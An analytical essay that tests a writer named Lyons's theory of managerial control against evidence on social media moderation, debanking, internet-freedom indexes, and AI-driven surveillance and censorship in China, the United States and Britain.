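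The documents showed that the FBI and other agencies regularly flagged posts and accounts to Twitter that they thought broke its rules. Twitter's staff decided what to do, and sometimes they did nothing. Renée DiResta, a researcher whose work on online propaganda became a target, says critics recast "occasional communication" as a mass conspiracy (DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). She has a stake in the matter, but Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, also told a court in 2023 that the documents did not show government coercion.

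Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022, and several people whose posts social media platforms had restricted joined the case that August. A federal judge ruled for them in July 2023 and barred many officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. An appeals court narrowed his order but agreed that some agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the order. It held that the plaintiffs could not trace particular restrictions to particular officials, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started doing so before the government contacted them. The court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

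The court's reasoning fits Lyons's theory rather well, although his opponents treat the ruling as a defeat for his side. He says that companies enforce the official line without being told to, and the court found that they had often acted on their own judgement. If he is right, the First Amendment offers no remedy, because it restrains only the government.

The actions of social media owners are a problem for Lyons's thesis. Musk dismissed most of Twitter's staff and restored thousands of banned accounts, and in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The two men changed the rules for billions of users against the wishes of many of their managers, although Burnham thought that owners had lost control of large companies.

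A month before the Missouri decision, the Supreme Court ruled on a case that more closely resembles Lyons's account of banks. A New York regulator had urged banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the National Rifle Association. The court held unanimously that officials may not use such pressure to punish a group for its views, and that the association could pursue its claim. A lower court later gave the regulator immunity from damages, so the association received no money.

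### What Washington has done since 2025

Trump's second administration has acted on nearly every item in Lyons's complaint. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop abridging lawful speech online. That same week he banned them from creating a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money that people hold directly with the central bank. Depending on the currency's design, officials might be able to watch or block payments, and Lyons expects the technology to do even more than AI to make detailed control of people easier. The European Central Bank is still preparing a digital euro and said in October 2025 that it could issue one in 2029 if the EU passes the necessary law.

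In April 2025, two months before Levine joined the State Department, it closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. An executive order that August required bank regulators to stop using "reputational risk" as a standard and to look for past political debanking. In December one of these regulators reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted lawful businesses between 2020 and 2023, including oil, coal, gun and cryptocurrency companies. This report is the best official evidence for Lyons's view of American banks, but its findings are preliminary and come from an agency that the president had told to look for such cases. They also mostly concern whole industries rather than individuals denied services for their opinions.

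But official pressure on speech didn't end. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the left-leaning group Media Matters and others for persuading advertisers to boycott social media platforms, according to Freedom House's *United States*. The administration also detained several foreign nationals for one to two months over non-violent posts (Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025)). The politicians responsible were elected on a promise to break the managers' power. So governments can pressure private institutions to punish critics whether or not a managerial class is in charge, and Lyons's theory isn't needed to explain this pressure.

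### Are the victories only exceptions?

Most people in Lyons's examples could fight back. Farage published the bank's papers and won an apology, the truckers' allies won twice in court, and PayPal backed down after a public outcry. American voters elected a president who shared their complaints. But in China, the authorities cut off the journalist Gao Yu's home and mobile internet in August 2024 in retaliation for her online writing (Yang), and she had no independent court to turn to.

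Lyons answers that such outcomes are "an exception to the rule". Farage is a famous politician with a television programme, and most customers who lose an account have neither an audience nor a lawyer. This is a fair point, but the cases that reach the newspapers are the ones most likely to end well, so nobody, including Lyons, can infer from them what usually happens. He also cites Farage's "very large database" of potentially thousands of similar cases, but a list of complaints doesn't show why the banks acted.

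The slowness of the courts is a better argument for Lyons. The Canadian freeze lasted about nine days, but the first judgment took almost two years, long after the protest had ended. A government that expects to lose in court years later may still think an unlawful order is worthwhile. Voters didn't punish Trudeau's party either, since it won the 2025 election under a new leader.

Charles Haywood, a right-wing reviewer of Lyons, expects further control to bring "diminishing, or negative, returns". He points out that close to half of American voters believed Trump had been cheated of victory in 2020, despite everything they were told. The belief was false, but its survival is good evidence that the supposed managers of American opinion had limited control over it.

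### Is the gap narrowing?

*Freedom on the Net*, a yearly index from the American research group Freedom House, offers a rough test. It gives countries up to 100 points for internet freedom, based on 21 questions. A country can earn up to 25 points for having few obstacles to access, 35 for few limits on content and 40 for few violations of users' rights. Local experts propose the scores, and reviewers compare and adjust them.

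| Edition | China | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 10 | 76 | 79 |
| 2023 | 9 | 76 | 79 |
| 2024 | 9 | 76 | 78 |
| 2025 | 9 | 73 | 76 |
| 2026 | among the lowest | 73 | 75 |

Between 2022 and 2025, the gap between China and the United States on the index shrank from 66 points to 64, and the gap between China and Britain from 69 to 67. All of the narrowing came from falling Western scores, as Lyons would predict, but it is tiny and results partly from the scale's lower limit. China already scores zero out of 40 for users' rights, so the index has little room to record harsher treatment there, while Western scores can keep falling.

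America's internet freedom score of 73 is its lowest ever, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Internet freedom declines in US, Germany* (2025). The score fell three points in the edition that covered Trump's return to office. Vesteinsson (2026) writes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* that the restrictions behind the fall have persisted, and gives the example of a Tennessee man whom police jailed for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

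Britain's falling Freedom House rating supports Lyons more directly. Police arrested over 12,000 people in 2023 under two laws on offensive communications, including for social media posts, more than double the number in 2017. Fewer than a tenth of the arrests led to a sentence (Freedom House's *United Kingdom*). The latest fall in the rating followed terrorism charges against people who had arranged Zoom meetings in support of Palestine Action, a banned protest group, so the people targeted are not only on the right.

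The index doesn't cover bank accounts or ESG scores, so it misses half of Lyons's argument. Britain lost a point in 2025 because false information online had contributed to riots, and Lyons would be unlikely to count that as a loss of freedom. He might also distrust Freedom House, which The Washington Times (2018) described as largely funded by the US government, although the government has since cut its support for the index.

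A second source does support this. The free speech group Article 19 no longer rates Britain as "open", according to The Critic's *The UK is no longer an "open" country for free expression*. On its question about state surveillance of the internet, Freedom House gave Britain only two points out of six in 2025. That was one of Britain's worst marks on any question, and it is by far the strongest support in the index for Lyons's comparison.

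## What does Lyons expect AI to do, and is it happening?

Britain scores badly on state surveillance, which is also where AI could do most to make Lyons's predictions come true. But he wrote little about AI in 2023. He mentions it once in the UnHerd extract, where he says that AI and "especially" central bank digital currencies will make "granular control easier". In the full essay, according to Charles Haywood's review in The American Conservative, Lyons fears that the regime will use AI to monitor communications and enforce the party line, in a system of "fully-automated narrative management".

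Both predictions depend on Lyons's claim that once managers can "solve" a troublesome person with a click, they "will not be able to resist hitting that button". His example is from 2023, when Amazon shut an American out of his "smart home" after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from his doorbell. Lyons says Amazon did this "because they can; and so, under a managerial regime, they must."

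The example is weaker than he makes it sound. The customer, Brandon Jackson, lost access to Amazon's voice assistant for about a week, but he could still control his lights by other means. Amazon restored his account after finding that he had done nothing wrong. The trouble began with a driver's complaint, and AI had no obvious part in it. Amazon also doesn't use every power it has. In 2020 it stopped letting American police use its facial recognition software, and a year later it extended the ban indefinitely.

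### From tool to ruler

AI has a larger role in Lyons's later writing. In January 2024 he published *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, which attacks technology investors and executives, such as Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk, who dislike "wokeness" but believe in limitless progress. Lyons argued that many of them rank people by intelligence, so they would have to defer to any AI cleverer than humans. In the Ottawa speech, published in The Upheaval, he called AI "the ultimate manager". He said that some members of the elite, whom he didn't name, want it to replace human self-government and eventually humanity itself.

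This is hard to reconcile with the doom loop, which depends on work that only managers can do. An AI system that can read reports and check compliance takes away some of that work, so a self-interested managerial class ought to resist it. Managers might instead use AI to take on jobs that were too big for human staff, which would keep the loop going. But if AI does shrink their class, power will pass to whoever owns or commands the machines, which would look more like old-fashioned ownership or dictatorship than like anything Burnham predicted.

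### Why AI makes control cheaper

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of 16 million people.

AI reduces the work needed to identify people. Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for people the police are looking for. If two lists are similar enough, the software alerts an officer. The police choose how similar the lists must be, and a looser setting flags more wanted people but also more innocent ones.

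AI may save even more labor in sorting messages. If a human censor needs five seconds to check a post, he or she can check about 5,800 in an eight-hour shift, so a platform with 100 million posts a day would need more than 17,000 censors on duty. Software can score every post and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Software can also link tax, travel and phone records that belong to the same person. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch considers this the most powerful use of personal data because it exposes relationships, movements and breaks in routine. The journalist Megan Stack interviewed her for a 2025 essay that appears in China Heritage's *Surveillance States*.

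Finally, AI chatbots can control what people read by refusing to answer questions or giving slanted replies. Users may notice when a post disappears, but they are less likely to notice when an answer leaves something out.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps the Chinese authorities comes from "AI-tocracy" (2023), a paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, along with almost three million government purchasing contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area.

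The economists used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest, because some kinds of weather make protests more likely whatever the local government has bought. Comparing protest counts in places with and without the technology would have been misleading, since officials who expect trouble buy more of it. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, the same weather led to less unrest. The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after they won a contract.

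The weather comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from that of other things the same governments may have done, such as hiring more police. News reports may also miss more protests in the places with the tightest control. Still, the findings support Lyons's view that officials buy these tools for "stability maintenance".

The police go further in the Xinjiang region, where China has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told IPS News that a police platform there combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants into risk scores. Officials can detain people for patterns of behaviour, without evidence of a specific crime. According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training",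 meaning internment camps. Lyons could have used this as a much stronger example than the social credit score.

Local authorities elsewhere in China use prediction too. Stack describes a project in Tianjin that analyses who is most likely to file complaints, and software in Nanning that can warn officials if "more than three key people" check into a hotel.

### Chinese censors and chatbots

In September 2025 a microphone at a Beijing parade caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Censors soon suppressed the topic on Chinese social media. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that one WeChat user sent a colleague a private message joking about Xi and immortality, and the colleague never received it. On the big Chinese platforms, software scans content first and human censors decide the ambiguous cases.

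Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks this system has a built-in weakness. Its software learns what to censor from examples of dissent, but repression leaves fewer examples to learn from, because frightened people write less dissent and use puns and code words for the rest. Posts from foreign platforms don't solve the problem, because their political slang is so different from the slang used inside China.

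Law may be too optimistic when he writes that AI can't censor ideas it has never read. The argument works better for older filters than for today's large language models, which learn from a vast range of text and can often work out a new pun from its context. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples that someone had compiled to help a language model find sensitive Chinese posts. It included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and an old idiom about how quickly followers desert a fallen leader.

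Law says it is unclear whether AI has much reduced what China spends on stability maintenance. By one Taiwanese estimate, China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on it in 2019, more than its official military budget. If this spending keeps rising even as software does more of the work, that will look a lot like Lyons's doom loop.

Chatbots come under separate rules, which since August 2023 have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A national standard in force since November 2025 specifies how to test for this. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, presumably so that it remains useful.

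The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. China Media Project explains that since the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, the party has aimed to "guide" public opinion, which includes promoting its own account of events as well as removing others. Ryan calls what chatbots add to this "informational gaslighting" and gives the example of an Alibaba model's response to a photograph of a human rights protest.

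"Narrative management" is therefore a fair description of what Chinese chatbots do. Western companies also decide what their models may say, and governments have begun to take an interest. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", which he contrasted with "woke AI". But the order covers only government purchases, and Americans who dislike one chatbot's political slant can use another.

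### Surveillance in the United States and Britain

American immigration enforcement comes closest to what Lyons feared. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced a $30 million contract with the data company Palantir for a new system. Stack reports the system is meant to give "near real time visibility" of people leaving the country and help decide whom to deport next. ICE officers also carry a phone app that checks people's faces against government databases. Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026 and said officers had used it more than 100,000 times.

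AI's role in screening visa holders is less clear. State Department officials described plans to use AI to search students' social media posts for grounds to revoke their visas, according to Stack. But when the policy came to trial that July, an ICE official testified that most of the names his team investigated came from Canary Mission, a private website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. His analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people. In September a federal judge ruled that targeting foreign students and academics for their political speech violated the First Amendment.

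British police use facial recognition mainly to look for wanted people. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the street. The scans led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, eight of them for black people. At that rate, scanning everyone in Britain once would produce about 220 false alerts, and probably more with a longer list of suspects. The force says it immediately deletes the data of people who don't match. But the government only began consulting on a law for facial recognition in December 2025, nearly ten years after the first trials, and a month later it said it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

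These cases support Lyons's prediction that AI would make detailed control easier. British police can now check a crowd of strangers, which no number of officers could do from memory. The purposes still differ greatly. Chinese local governments buy facial recognition after protests, while the Metropolitan Police publishes its arrests and errors, and American judges can rule against a visa policy.

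### Who has set limits?

Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to them being treated badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as governments, but doesn't apply to national security. It would probably rule out a city scheme that used AI to cut someone's heating discount because of how they sorted their rubbish, but not a court's list of people who refuse to pay their debts. The same law bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases involving serious crimes, terrorist threats or missing people.

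The European Union's ban on social credit systems is awkward for Lyons, because the EU fits his picture of managerial rule as well as almost any institution, and he would expect it to be building such a system. He could point out that a long law on AI creates plenty of work for lawyers and compliance officers, but they would be working to stop the kind of control he warns about.

In the United States, the limits have come mostly from the states. In May 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its government from buying private data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives then passed a measure that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

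Companies can also refuse, as Anthropic did when it would not let the government use its AI model, Claude, for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. The government maintained that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. A judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

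OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, quickly agreed to work with the military. It said its terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and automated decisions like "social credit". The Trump administration, which Lyons joined, treated Anthropic much as he says a party-state treats any institution that won't take its side.

### Does a government that opposes managers watch people less?

If the managerial class causes surveillance, then surveillance should slow, or at least meet resistance from the top, when an elected government sets out to break that class. But it should keep growing until a court, a legislature or a supplier stops it if governments of any kind find cheap surveillance tools hard to resist.

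The American record since 2025 fits the second explanation better. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump set up to cut the bureaucracy, sought access to Social Security files that include medical and bank records. By April 2025 it had begun combining immigration data with Social Security and tax data. An executive order described the separation of such records as a source of "waste, fraud and abuse", although Congress had passed the Privacy Act of 1974 to limit the sharing of personal data between agencies. Earlier governments also watched people online. Stack notes that under Joe Biden the Department of Homeland Security searched social media for discussions of abortion.

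Lyons could reply that an election replaces only the people at the top and leaves the agencies, their contractors and their habits in place. In the Ottawa speech he described the managers as a "permanent" ruling class that "transcends the state". ICE's growth lends this reply some support, since Congress gave the agency about $75 billion in 2025 and the number of its officers more than doubled.

But the reply doesn't explain why political appointees and Musk's recruits demanded the Social Security records while career officials resisted. Michelle King, a career official who was acting head of the Social Security Administration, left her post in February 2025 after a dispute over access. In June the Supreme Court let Musk's team see the records for the time being. In this case the permanent bureaucracy restrained surveillance until its opponents overrode it.

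Lyons has a better answer in his 2024 essay. He had already said that the tech right was not conservative, that many of its members barely concealed their admiration for China, and that they would accept a strong state if it delivered progress. On this view, Musk's data gathering reflects the same faith in technical control that the managers have, but with different people in charge. Lyons expected the tech right to fall out with conservatives eventually, but advised against "breaking up with friends and allies" during the fight against the managerial regime.

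That explanation keeps one part of "managerialism", the belief that society can be run like a machine, but no longer ties that belief to the managerial class. Laruelle's *Socialism with a Robot's Face* makes a similar convergence argument without relying on Lyons. Chinese planners and Palantir both assume that enough data will close the gap between what a state intends and what happens. Laruelle thinks Western governments are building "the same kind of state, more slowly", but also insists that courts, journalists and parliaments still make the West different in kind. Lyons's own line about Amazon suggests an even simpler explanation, "because they can", which would apply to almost any government, and adding "under a managerial regime" explains little more.

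### Haywood's objections

Haywood doubted all this in 2023, calling AI "probably grossly overrated vaporware". He was wrong, since Chinese platforms use AI to censor a population with more than a billion internet users, and governments on three continents use it to identify people.

Haywood's second objection was that Lyons contradicts himself, since a system that becomes more complex until it fails can't also achieve total control. Lyons thinks complete control is impossible, and in 2024 he wrote that technology tends to produce "over-complexity, fragility, and weakness". But a system can fail at its official purpose and still frighten people. ICE's app once gave two wrong names for the same detained woman, and the mistake did little harm to the agency. An agency can tolerate many such errors before they threaten its power, so people under surveillance can take little comfort from Haywood's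 point.

Complex systems may be more vulnerable in a crisis. In November 2022 Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper against Covid restrictions, and Law says the government was slow to respond to a form of dissent it had not seen before. Within two weeks it had given in and dropped most of the restrictions. But police used phone data to trace people who had been near the protests, and later detained some who had taken part.

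Haywood's remaining argument was that the same technology lets citizens communicate outside government control. This holds up well in the West, where people can move to another platform or run an AI model on their own computers. China Media Project reports that programmers have released versions of DeepSeek's models that they say are free of Chinese censorship. The argument is weaker in China. Noema's *China’s Inclusive Authoritarianism* calls the country's networks a "two-way platform", because the state can use them to watch citizens and citizens can use them to expose corrupt officials. But the state can also use those complaints in political purges, and it can block a joke about Xi on WeChat before any friend receives it.
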